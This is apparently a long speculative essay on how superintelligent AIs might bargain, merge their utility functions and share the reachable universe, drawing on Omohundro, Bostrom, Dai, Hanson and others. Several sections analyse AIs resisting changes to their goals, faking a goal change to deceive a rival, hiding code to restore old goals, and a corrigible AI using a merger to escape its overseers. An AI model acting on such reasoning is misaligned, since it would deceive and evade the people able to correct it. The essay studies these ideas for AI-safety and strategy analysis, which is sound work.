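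An early commitment makes sense only if the AI expects others to make it too. The AI in the story learns this by simulating its rival, but a real one would have to simulate a mind it had never observed. Statements from the rival wouldn't help much either because, as *MAD with Aliens?* points out, they are hard to verify over such distances without a physical visit. Inspecting the rival after the AIs meet might not show whether it committed early, since an AI that finds it is the weaker one has a strong incentive to rewrite itself to be generous and claim that it always was.

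### Terms set by the stronger side

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), one side of a compromise is strong enough to dictate the terms. The opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, describes a future in which AI never worked, so the parties are three species rather than AIs. An exploding star attracts a ship from each. The Babyeaters eat their own children and consider this moral. The Superhappies can't accept that anyone should suffer, and have much better technology than the other two.

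All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* quotes the Superhappies' proposal to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species". Under the proposal, the Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children became self-aware. Humans would give up pain. The Superhappies would take up human art and humor, and would eat young that were never conscious. The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies decide to change them anyway.

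One reader asked how the Superhappies could consider their offer fair when they had written it themselves and the Babyeaters had rejected it. The reader thought they should at least have kept offering more until the Babyeaters accepted. Others wondered why the Superhappies still adopted some Babyeater values after the talks failed. Yudkowsky answered that they were simply being nice. In the story, then, the Babyeaters get their share because the stronger side is already kind, not because they have any bargaining power. A paperclip AI has no such kindness, so it would offer the thumbtack AI only what it had to.

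In one of the story's two endings, the humans accept the changes. In the other, which Yudkowsky calls the true ending, a human crew blows up the star that connects human space to the aliens, although there isn't time to evacuate most of the 15 billion people who live there. The humans would have had almost no chance in a war, but they could still put themselves out of reach. A weak AI might do something similar by sending copies of itself away at nearly the speed of light. A stronger AI that wanted it to merge would then have to offer more than the weak AI could expect to keep by fleeing.

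## Why would an AI that protects its goals agree to change them?

An AI that merges gives up its original goal, whatever terms it gets. The paperclip AI either rewrites itself to care about thumbtacks as well, or hands everything it owns to a successor that cares about both. Yet many people who expect advanced AIs to pursue goals like making paperclips also expect them to resist any change to those goals.

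In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) made an early case that an AI will tend to protect its utility function from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games. It would resist being made to want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

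The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. Bostrom (2012) explains in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The tendency applies only to final goals, so the paperclip AI will readily switch from mining one asteroid to another when it learns that the second has more iron.

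Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. Software can move to another machine or make exact copies of itself, so it may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. The paperclip AI should therefore accept being shut down during joint construction, but on the face of it, it should object to a successor that also aims to make thumbtacks.

### The exceptions

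Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom thinks an AI would always protect its goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes three exceptions, which all arise because an AI has to store its utility function physically. The first is a utility function that refers to itself. An AI that wanted its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible would do best to overwrite it. An AI might also delete parts of a very large utility function to save space. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an AI might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then show the function to its rivals. Revenge may use up resources, but rivals who know that the AI wants it are less likely to attack.

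Bostrom's list is similar but broader:

- Others can see the agent's goals and treat it better if the goals are different.
- Others care what the agent's goals are, and the agent wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- The agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of the utility function takes a lot of storage or processing and will probably never affect a decision.

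For mergers, the most important reason to change goals is that an agent may otherwise miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of them. Bostrom suggests that it could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Agents that could change their goals flexibly and transparently could enforce deals with each other this way.

A merger goes further than a promise. An AI that wants to keep its promises will make the thumbtacks it promised, but unlike a successor that wants thumbtacks, it has no reason to make more if it later discovers a way to make them using fewer resources.

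### Judging the change by the old goals

Agreeing to change its goals doesn't contradict the paperclip AI's reason for protecting them, because it judges the merger by its present goals and so counts only paperclips. If it keeps its goals and fights, it can expect 48 paperclips. If it merges on terms set by the odds of victory, it can expect 60. Continuing to want only paperclips usually helps it get more of them, but here it would lead to 12 fewer on average.

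Omohundro applies the same reasoning to harsher cases. A defeated military AI would rather accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones than be destroyed. A very poor AI might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products.

If the paperclip AI agreed to make 40 thumbtacks in exchange for peace but still wanted only paperclips, it would stop making thumbtacks once its rival had disarmed. This is the commitment problem. Changing its goals is worthwhile because the rival can see the change and trust the AI to keep making thumbtacks.

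*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change its goals. The AI must expect the change to serve its old utility function better, it must care how other agents treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function, at least in part. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would probably not change its goals, because it would not care how others treated it.

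The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and his co-authors dispute a strong version of it, arguing that a more intelligent AI will better understand how changing its goals could influence its peers.

They also point out that the AI would do even better by pretending to change. If the paperclip AI could fake a merger, it might get all 100 units after the thumbtack AI disarmed. Suppose that getting caught leads to the war it would have fought anyway, which is worth 48 units. Faking then beats an honest merger, worth 60, if the chance of success is above about 23%. To remove this incentive, the thumbtack AI's inspections would need to catch more than about 77% of attempts.

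### AIs that would refuse

This argument assumes that the paperclip AI cares about its goals only because they lead to paperclips. It might also value keeping its goals for their own sake. Bostrom mentions that an AI's final goals about its own goals could be a reason to change them, but they could equally be a reason to keep them. The humans in *Three Worlds Collide* who blow up a star rather than let aliens remove their capacity for pain seem to have such a preference.

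Such an AI would refuse to merge if it valued remaining a pure paperclip maximizer at more than 12 paperclips, the difference between merger and war. If the AIs could instead keep a 60-40 border by spending 5 units each on guards, the paperclip AI would get 55 paperclips and keep its goals. It would then prefer the border to the merger if it valued keeping its goals at more than 5 paperclips.

An AI that judged the future by whatever goals it would have by then would pose a different problem. It might replace its desire for paperclips with a desire for something it already had. It would then have no reason to bargain for paperclips, and no partner could rely on any goal it agreed to adopt. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, raise the possibility that highly intelligent systems will change their goals to something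 easier to achieve.

### Keeping the successor to the deal

Once the merger is complete, the parents need the successor to have normal goal-content integrity. The successor judges any proposed change by the compromise utility function, so it has a reason to keep both parts of that function and not reopen the bargain.

Miller and colleagues suggest, though, that an AI that rewrites itself could first hide a virus near its code to restore its old utility function later. The rewritten AI would want to prevent this, so it would spend resources searching for anything its former self had hidden. Other AIs would also suspect a hidden virus and trust the change less. Joint construction reduces this problem because both parent AIs examine the new program before it runs.

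A successor can also end up working against one parent's original goal without breaking any rule. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that both adopt a utility function giving half its weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third AI whose utility function rewards thumbtacks and penalizes paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so the original paperclip maximizer voluntarily ends up opposing paperclips.

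Suppose the merged AI expects 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks if it fights the third AI, or 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips if it gives in. If it gives each item a weight of one half, fighting scores 60 and giving in scores 75, so it gives in.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximizer should have protected itself by agreeing to the first change only on the condition that it would never change its utility function again unless the change also looked good by its original one. The condition would have to cover ordinary deals as well, since the merged AI could keep its utility function and still agree to stop making paperclips. It would also leave the thumbtack side worse off, with 60 thumbtacks from a war instead of 150 from peace.

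The parents might not want such a condition if they had to decide before meeting a third AI. Suppose they think the third AI is equally likely to hate paperclips or thumbtacks. Without the condition, each parent has an even chance of getting 150 units of its product or none, for an average of 75. With it, each gets 60. Parents with linear utility would therefore leave the condition out, and one of them would later end up with none of its product.

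### Copies that drift apart

Goal-content integrity gives an AI a reason to protect its goals, but the AI may not be able to protect them everywhere. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge considered how large a mind could grow before its parts stopped sharing the same values. Human empires have stayed limited in size partly because rulers need generals and officials, who may prefer to take power or keep the taxes for themselves. An AI can send a copy of itself instead, which removes much of this problem at short range.

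The speed of light limits how quickly a mind spread over a large distance can think. Signals would take minutes to cross a mind that filled a shell around a star, so it might have one thought every few minutes. A mind spread between our sun and Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would take years. An expanding AI would therefore have to send out successors that could think for themselves. A probe in a galaxy billions of light-years away might exchange only a few thoughts with its sender over billions of years.

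Millidge argues that the rate at which these successors diverge limits how far a single set of values can spread. An AI has little reason to send out a probe that it expects to end up with different goals. Millidge compares divergence within a large mind to cancer, in which some cells multiply at the body's expense, so the mind would need defenses against its own parts.

The talk was openly speculative and did not estimate how often a copy loses the original goals, though the outcome depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a line of probes crosses a billion light-years in hops of a million light-years, building a new copy at each stop, for a total of 1,000 copies. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the original goals, about 37% of such lines will still have them at the end. If the chance is 1 in a million, about 99.9% will.

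Simple copying errors should be easy to prevent, because AIs can store several copies of their goals and compare them. Changes that happen while a distant copy learns and redesigns itself seem much harder to rule out. Omohundro adds that an AI will usually want to preserve itself even if many copies of it exist, since it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs.

The paperclip AI's colonies could drift just as easily if it had kept its own domain, so drift alone isn't a reason to avoid merging. But a compromise has one special weakness, which follows from Bostrom's exception about storage. Suppose a distant colony of the successor has only matter that is far better for paperclips than for thumbtacks. The thumbtack part of its utility function might never affect a decision there, so the colony might delete it to save space. This would be absurd for a goal as simple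 as thumbtacks, but less so for one as complicated as human values. If the colony later had to bargain with another AI, it would no longer represent the interests of one of its parents.

Millidge also suggested that merging might be temporary. Slime molds spend part of their lives as single cells, which gather into one body to reproduce and then disperse. Minds might similarly combine for a purpose and separate afterwards. The members would have to keep their own goals somewhere, which makes this closer to an alliance than to joint construction.

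### Goals inside a neural network

The argument so far also works only if each AI has a utility function it can write down. Ngo doubted that joint construction would help AIs whose goals are implicit in a neural network, and a reader had raised a similar objection with Dai in 2019.

Dai replied that the AIs only have to find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, not turn their goals into formulas. They could then build a successor that optimizes a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. Those outputs have no common scale, so the AIs would probably still need to understand something of what happens inside the networks to choose the weights.

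A network can also mistakenly give a high score to something its owner wouldn't want. A successor that searches hard for high scores is likely to find such mistakes, and it would have two networks to search instead of one.

The evaluating part may also be impossible to separate from the rest of the AI. In that case, Dai expected that someone would build nearly as intelligent AIs with separable goals, which could merge and would outcompete the others. More generally, designers can explore many more kinds of minds than biological evolution did, and some of those minds are bound to be much better at coordinating than humans. Another reader doubted that coordination always wins, because an agent that enjoys the benefits without contributing does even better. Dai answered that the relevant kind of cooperation includes some way to ensure that it is mutual.

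In 2023 a skeptic raised the objection again, writing that if AIs don't have explicit utility functions, saying they could merge them is not much better than saying humans could. Dai replied that AIs that keep improving themselves will probably end up with an explicit and stable representation of their values, because it protects them from drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. Dai added that AIs without one can still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. The nearest human equivalent may be having and raising children together, though Dai expected AIs to find their version much easier and more effective.

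Omohundro's work supports the first reply. An AI that modifies itself knows that its future versions will do the same, so it should make its present goals clear if those changes are to serve them. Omohundro also appeals to the risk of exploitation. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever.

But clarifying one's goals can also change them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that becoming an expected utility maximizer may require an agent to give up some of what it values. The change is worthwhile only if the agent values protection from exploitation more than what it gives up, which is most likely in a highly competitive environment. A group of agents might also agree to stay a little irrational to get along.

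Dai's second reply seems stronger because it doesn't depend on what AIs eventually become. The parents have to agree on a successor, be able to check it, and know their own goals well enough to tell whether it would serve those goals. They don't have to produce a formula for everything they want.

### AIs that accept human correction

AI safety researchers often want to build AIs that let people shut them down or change how they work, a property called corrigibility. Dai pointed out in 2019 that such an AI might be unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way.

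Suppose human overseers can correct the paperclip AI, and it proposes a merger to the thumbtack AI. If the overseers can also correct the successor, they could order it to stop making thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI expects 32 units from war and 40 from the merger, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance of such an order is above 20%. If the overseers can't correct the successor, the paperclip AI has used the merger to escape their control, which a corrigible AI isn't supposed to do.

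Dai expects the ability to merge to be an important part of an AI's competitiveness. A safe AI that is as intelligent as its rivals might still lose to a group of AIs that can combine. Dai gave this as a reason for pessimism about some approaches to AI safety.

Corrigible AIs would have other options. They could keep a border between them, if their overseers were willing to honor it. If both AIs answered to the same people, they could merge and those people could still correct the merged AI. The overseers could also negotiate the merger themselves and agree to give up control when it takes effect. They would then lose the ability to correct mistakes just as their AI became part of something much more powerful, so they would need to be very confident that they had specified the right goals.

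### Pressure to settle on simple goals

Few people could specify their goals with that much confidence. Yet the prospect of mergers could push them to settle on simplified goals too early, a concern raised in the debate over Ngo's coalitions. Dai thinks this pressure would affect even people who only wanted to defend themselves against a winning coalition. He also argued in 2023 that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximizers, would find it easier to make their goals explicit and build joint successors.

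Goal-content integrity would make this kind of mistake permanent. If people had to write down how much they cared about art, wildlife and the welfare of future generations before a merger, the successor would protect whatever they wrote, including the parts they would have corrected after another century of thought.

Ngo hoped that agents would resist this pressure together. He also suggested what he called a generational contract, in which powerful agents continue to devote some of their resources to the values of their weaker ancestors. The ancestors would then have less reason to fight their successors.

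Another participant doubted that complicated goals would be much of a handicap. An AI could pursue the fairly simple goal of keeping humans alive and returning the resources to them later, without knowing how people would use them. In a merger, people could ask for 40 units of matter to be set aside for whatever they eventually decide. The other side would only have to verify the amount. This looks like a good solution, although it turns that part of the merger back into a partition.

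With many competitors, AIs could face pressure to do more than simplify their goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that first gives half the weight in its utility function to its programmers' welfare, so that they won't turn it off. It then cuts the weight on paperclips to a third to make room for the rest of humanity, and later makes itself hate giving in to blackmail. After expanding into space, it meets thousands of AIs as capable as itself. Each can gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its original goals to influence the others, and eventually they nearly all want the same thing. Paperclips keep only a small percentage of the weight in its utility function.

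This outcome depends on four conditions. Many AIs must be competing for resources they need to survive, even a slight disadvantage must be fatal, all the AIs must have the same technology, and they must fail to coordinate to limit the competition. In one of the paper's examples, the AIs meet in random pairs every day, and those that devote a larger share of their utility function to being good partners get more resources. If most are struggling to survive, that share approaches 100%.

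Millidge doubts that fierce competition makes all competitors alike. Plankton compete intensely in a mostly uniform ocean, yet many species coexist, partly because when one becomes very common, others can benefit from specializing against it. Miller and colleagues also allow that there may be no single best utility function, since what works near a black hole may not work between galaxies.

Two AIs at a border are far from this situation, because neither has to be the perfect partner to survive. Even among thousands of AIs, those able to merge could escape the fourth condition, for example by agreeing that none of them will reduce the weight on its original goals below 50%. But an AI could secretly go below the limit and show the change only to one neighbor, which would then prefer it as an ally.

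## What mix of values would the cosmos end up with?

A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI compete for matter, but neither one's utility function penalizes the other's product. Many pairs of goals are easier to combine, and some are much harder. How a merged AI uses its region depends on the weight each goal gets, how many resources each goal takes, and whether satisfying one goal interferes with the other.

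Suppose the paperclip AI meets an AI that wants as many red objects as possible. If painting uses no matter, their successor turns all 100 units of matter into red paperclips, and both original AIs get the most they could from it. The weights on the two goals hardly affect this outcome. Even if painting used up 5% of the matter, the successor would leave the paperclips unpainted only if the paperclip AI's weight were above 0.95.

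Now suppose the other AI wants as few paperclips as possible. War would still lead to 48 paperclips on average. The paperclip AI wants a deal that produces more than 48, and its opponent wants one that produces fewer, so no deal is better than war for both. Peace would save matter, but an AI that only wants to stop matter from becoming paperclips doesn't value that. These two would merge only if they cared about something else that war would damage.

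Goals that need few resources can do well with very little weight. Suppose a region has 100 units of matter, and one AI wants only a single unit left as a nature reserve while the other wants paperclips. If each side's best outcome counts as 1, the successor keeps the reserve as long as the weight on the first AI's goal is above about 1%, because the reserve reduces the possible paperclips by only a hundredth. The first AI then gets everything it wants despite entering the merger with almost no power, and the rest of the region becomes paperclips.

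### Why the order of meeting matters

By the time an AI has crossed a few hundred million light-years, it and the next AI it meets may each have merged several times. The final mix of values then depends on the order in which the AIs met.

Suppose three AIs have sizes 1, 1 and 2 and share output in proportion to their power. If power grows with the square of size, the large AI is four times as powerful as each small one. When all three meet at once, each small AI gets about 17% of the output and the large one gets about 67%. If the two small AIs merge first, their successor has size 2 and is as powerful as the large AI. It gets half of the output, so each small AI gets 25%.

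The table shows how the results change with the order and with how quickly power grows. Each cell gives the two small AIs' shares, then the large one's. In the last row, the second figure belongs to the small AI that joins late.

| Who merges first | Power grows with the square of size | Power grows in step with size | Power grows with the square root of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 17, 17, 67 | 25, 25, 50 | 29, 29, 41 |
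| The two small AIs | 25, 25, 50 | 25, 25, 50 | 25, 25, 50 |
| The large AI and one small AI | 18, 10, 72 | 25, 25, 50 | 26, 37, 37 |

The order in which AIs merge makes no difference if power grows exactly in proportion to size. If power grows faster than size, AIs gain by merging early and the latecomer loses. If it grows more slowly, perhaps because defense is easy, the latecomer does better than it would in a three-way meeting, so each AI would prefer that the others merge first.

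Longer chains of mergers can give AIs that started out equal very unequal shares. Suppose there are four AIs of size 1, and power grows as the square of size. Two of them merge, then merge with the third, then with the fourth. The first two each end up with 36% of the weight in the final utility function, the third with 18% and the fourth with 10%. If they had merged in pairs and the pairs had then merged, each would have 25%.

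These figures are shares of output, not weights in the utility function. The order of merging also changes the weights, but the merged utility function can still be a weighted sum. For example, if a successor that weights two goals equally merges on equal terms with a third AI, the new weights are 1/4 for each of the successor's goals and 1/2 for the third AI's goal.

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong left open whether the order of meeting matters under his own rule. With linear utility and uniform matter, that rule gives everything to the AI that owns more, so the order can decide which AI gets everything. Suppose three AIs own 1.01, 1 and 2 units of matter. If the first two merge, their successor makes only the first AI's product and owns 2.01 units, so it also wins against the third. The first AI ends up with everything, although it started with about a quarter of the matter. If the third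 AI had met either of the others first, it would have ended up with everything.

The AIs could promise to recalculate the shares whenever a newcomer arrives, as if everyone had met at once. But in the first example, recalculating would cut each small AI's share from 25% to 17%, so the small AIs would refuse to promise this if they knew a larger AI was coming. They might agree before they knew who else was out there, but an AI that hasn't met anyone has nobody to agree with.

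### When expanding AIs would meet

Astronomy can partly answer which expanding AIs would meet, and when. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily in every direction, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. The model applies whether or not the civilizations are AIs.

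It begins with a puzzle about why humans appeared so early. Advanced life may have to pass through several steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by a given time then grows in proportion to that time raised to the power of the number of steps. Most advanced life should therefore appear long after today, on planets around stars that outlive the sun. Hanson and colleagues explain humans' early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any life that evolves in empty space has to do so early.

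One estimate of how often expanding civilizations arise is based on the assumption that today is a fairly typical date for one to start. The estimate of their speed is based on the fact that astronomers haven't seen any. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see huge altered regions in the sky. If they expand at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive not long after the light that reveals them, so few unoccupied places have a view of one.

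On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. One that started from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would end up with between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The earliest civilizations usually get the largest domains, and later ones fill the gaps between them. If a civilization's power grows faster than the size of its domain, the goals of the earliest would dominate any mix of values.

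Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens after two civilizations meet, and they mention wars and peaceful borders as possibilities. Their figures for final size, however, assume that each side keeps what it has.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the theory of hard steps, and offers a simpler model that doesn't need it. The model's inputs are how often a galaxy launches a wave of expansion, how fast the wave moves, and when the first waves could have started. If waves could start as early as 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and traveled at a tenth of the speed of light, one galaxy in a million launching one would be enough to fill half the universe by now. For waves near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. The borders of expanding AIs could therefore meet even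 if very few galaxies ever produced one.

It is much less certain whether any grabby civilizations are within our reach. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the answer depends on how we should reason from our own existence. If we favor theories on which more observers like us exist, future neighbors are almost certain. If we favor theories on which we are typical of the civilizations that exist, there is about an 85% chance that the part of the universe we could ever affect contains no grabby civilizations. This second approach would also predict neighbors if we knew that planets around very long-lived stars could support advanced life.

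If the 85% figure is right, an AI from Earth would probably never meet another AI to merge with, and would pursue only its own goals in its part of the universe.

An empty sky is also weaker evidence of fast expansion if machines can settle galaxies without visibly changing them, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of expansion speed would then no longer hold. Neighbors might be expanding much more slowly without our knowing.

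### How far a compromise could spread

Even at the speed of light, nothing that leaves Earth today can reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.6 billion light-years away, because space is expanding too quickly. The reachable region has only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. A chain of mergers can't get around this limit, because goals passed from one AI to the next still can't travel faster than light.

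There would still be room for many mergers inside this region. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues assume, a domain of the size they predict has a radius of about 0.2 to 1.5 billion light-years, so more than a thousand would fit. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a simulated world that matches our observations especially well and has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, which works out to roughly 300 within reach.

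Keeping one domain together is harder. According to Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, if an AI expands at more than about 26% of the speed of light and never meets anyone, most of the space it eventually settles can never send a signal home. That fraction is about 70% at half the speed of light and 7/8 near the speed of light. A home galaxy and a colony a billion light-years away could exchange only about 14 messages before the expansion of space made further contact impossible.

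News of a merger at one border also has to overtake the AI's own probes on the far side. By Olson's figures, for an AI that starts today and expands at half the speed of light, the news can catch up only if the meeting happens before the AI has covered about 2.8 billion light-years. Domains of the size Hanson and colleagues predict are small enough for the news to catch up. In a domain that grew much larger before its first meeting, colonies at the far edge would never hear of the deal and would go on making only paperclips.

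The news may also come too late to make much difference. If the paperclip AI converts matter as soon as it reaches it, a merger affects only the matter it hasn't used yet. The AIs could compensate by giving the thumbtack AI a larger share near the border, where there is still matter to divide.

Values would blend best among AIs that start fairly close together and meet early. Even then, the cosmos would have no single mix, because each place can receive goals only from AIs that started near enough to reach it. Neighboring regions might get most of their values from the same AIs. For AIs starting today, two regions more than about 33 billion light-years apart couldn't get values from any of the same AIs, because none could reach both. Their values would be similar only if similar AIs had arisen independently in both regions.

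### Parties with nothing to bargain with

An AI that can't win, flee or destroy anything gets no share under bargaining rules that start from what each side could get without a deal. Humans who don't control an AI of their own get no share either.

Robin Hanson hoped that the robots' own laws would protect people too, and compared the situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbors who respect property rights, and in a very rich universe even modest savings would buy a comfortable life. Dai objected that AIs able to merge would need no such laws, and added that a comfortable retirement would still waste most of what humanity might have achieved with the universe.

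One of Dai's readers drew a comparison with colonialism. European nations fought each other constantly, yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves. The reader imagined a Native American prophet who advised his people to register as a nation, sign treaties, and trust the laws and balance of power that kept peace among Europeans. The advice would have been disastrous. In the same way, AIs with different owners and goals might compete fiercely and still reach a deal that left humans out.

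The same reader wondered whether conflicts become gentler as the parties get better at coordinating. A defeated AI might surrender quickly and survive with less influence over the future. That would benefit defeated AIs, but not necessarily anyone too weak to be worth negotiating with.

The European powers, however, drew borders and kept their own interests rather than merging. This suggests that strong parties can shut out weak ones with an ordinary treaty, as Yudkowsky argued about AIs in 2004. A merger would also end the weak parties' chance to make themselves useful to one strong party against another, as small nations sometimes did in wars between empires.

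Some people expect a world with many powers to be better for outsiders than a world with one, even if none of the powers shares the outsiders' values. One philosopher looked for a strong reason to believe this and didn't find one. If one AI fills the universe with paperclips, replacing it with several that make paperclips, staples and thumbtacks doesn't help someone who wants none of these. Rivals might keep each other from pursuing their goals to extremes, but it is hard to think of a convincing example. Friction between them might produce something healthier, like an ecosystem, but it isn't clear why outsiders would like the result. If friction does protect outsiders, merging would remove that protection.

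Having more AIs does raise the chance that a given value gets at least a small share, though. Suppose each AI has an independent 1% chance of caring about human welfare. If a single AI controls everything, there is a 1% chance that human welfare gets the whole universe and a 99% chance that it gets nothing. If 100 AIs divide the universe equally, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them cares, and each one that does has 1% of the resources. The expected share is 1% in both cases, but people who would be satisfied with a few thousand galaxies should much prefer the second. A merger would preserve this advantage only if the successor had to give every parent a share, because an AI that maximized a plain weighted sum of linear utilities might give nothing to the values of parents with little weight.

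This assumes that a fairly wide range of values would count as caring about human welfare. If an AI had to share someone's exact values for the result to be any good, the chance of that might be so low that even 100 AIs wouldn't help.

### AIs that never meet

*The Hour I First Believed* extends the idea of a shared utility function to a hypothetical pact between superintelligences in different universes, which can never reach each other. They can't communicate, but each can work out which other universes exist and simulate the minds in them. This allows acausal trade, in which each side keeps its half of a bargain because it predicts that the other will. For example, a paperclip AI might spare a small civilization in its own universe, while an AI that wants to protect sentient beings turns an uninhabited star in another universe into paperclips.

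Working out every such trade separately would be tedious, so in the essay each superintelligence calculates what the others probably want, simulates the negotiation, and replaces its values with an average of everyone's. Mortals too weak to take part could become provisional members of this pact. If they did what the full members wanted in their own universe, those members would try to help them from other universes, for example by simulating an afterlife.

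The pact requires much more than a merger between two AIs that meet at a border. Other universes must exist, and superintelligences must be able to predict the inhabitants of those universes from first principles and must care about places they will never see. *The Hour I First Believed* also assumes that joining is always better than staying out, even from a selfish point of view. This is doubtful for AIs with linear utility, since maximizing a weighted average of their utility functions can leave one with nothing while another gets everything. The members would need a rule that guaranteed each a gain.

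*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) makes a related proposal that doesn't require anyone to simulate anyone else. It starts from a game by Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must reply without talking to each other. Each player who cooperates earns every other player $2, and each player who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating. Yet if all 20 defect, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38. A player who thinks the others will probably make the same choice therefore has a reason to cooperate.

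A very large universe probably contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. If one of them helps the others achieve their goals whenever this takes little away from its own, that is evidence that the others do the same. The correlation between any two agents may be weak, but if one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, 10 million more of them will cooperate on average.

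Two AIs that can't contact each other might still gain by pursuing each other's goals. Suppose a paperclip AI has 100 units of matter, each of which can make 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks, and a thumbtack AI has 100 units that can each make 1 thumbtack or 2 paperclips. If each pursues its own goal, they make 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. If each pursues the other's goal, they make 200 of each. Neither can check what the other does, so the paperclip AI should switch only if its choice raises the probability that the other switches by more than 50 percentage points. If there were 1,000 such thumbtack AIs, a rise of 1 point for each would be enough, since about 10 more of them would switch and make 2,000 paperclips. The gain would be smaller if those AIs also served many other parties' goals.

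When agents differ in what they have and want, it is hard to say what cooperation means. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and have different tastes. Each must send boxes of cake to the others without discussing it. Many ways of sharing the cake would make all three better off, but the players need to choose the same one. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights chosen so that everyone gains equally from the compromise.

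Those weights are very different from the ones two AIs would agree on at a border. Nobody can threaten an agent in another part of the universe, so the odds of winning a war are irrelevant. An agent may also help someone who can't return the favor, because its choice is evidence about what others will do when they are in a position to help. Free riders aren't a major problem as long as enough agents cooperate.

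The proposal needs a controversial theory of decision-making. Someone who counts only what a choice causes will defect in Hofstadter's game, because one player's letter doesn't affect what the others choose. The agents must also care about distant parts of the universe and know something about what the others want. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025, but adds that the organization doesn't currently treat it as a research priority.

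### Guessing what an unknown AI wants

Suppose an AI detects a large neighbor it knows nothing about. If mergers are common, the neighbor is probably the product of several mergers, so the AI should expect it to have a mixture of goals. The mixture would favor the goals of AIs that started early, grew large or merged at the right time. It would contain few pairs of directly opposed goals, because AIs with such goals would have had nothing to gain from peace and would have fought instead of merging.

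The AI could try to estimate which values would go into the mix. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that expanding civilizations might simulate the histories of others to learn about the values of those they may later meet. Oesterheld looks for evidence in biological and cultural evolution, though he expects it to be weak. Studying evolution might help predict the values of the creatures that built an AI, but it would help much less with an AI whose builders got its goals wrong.

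Mergers make such guesses more reliable in one respect. A neighbor that is a mixture of ten AIs may care about a particular goal as much, on average, as a single AI would, but it is less likely to ignore that goal entirely or to care about nothing else. An AI with a common goal is therefore more likely to find that its neighbor already shares that goal to some degree.

The AI also has to find out how many parties it is dealing with, which is hard because two AIs that have divided their territory can look like one merged AI from a distance. If they are separate, the AI could try to reach a deal with one of them first.
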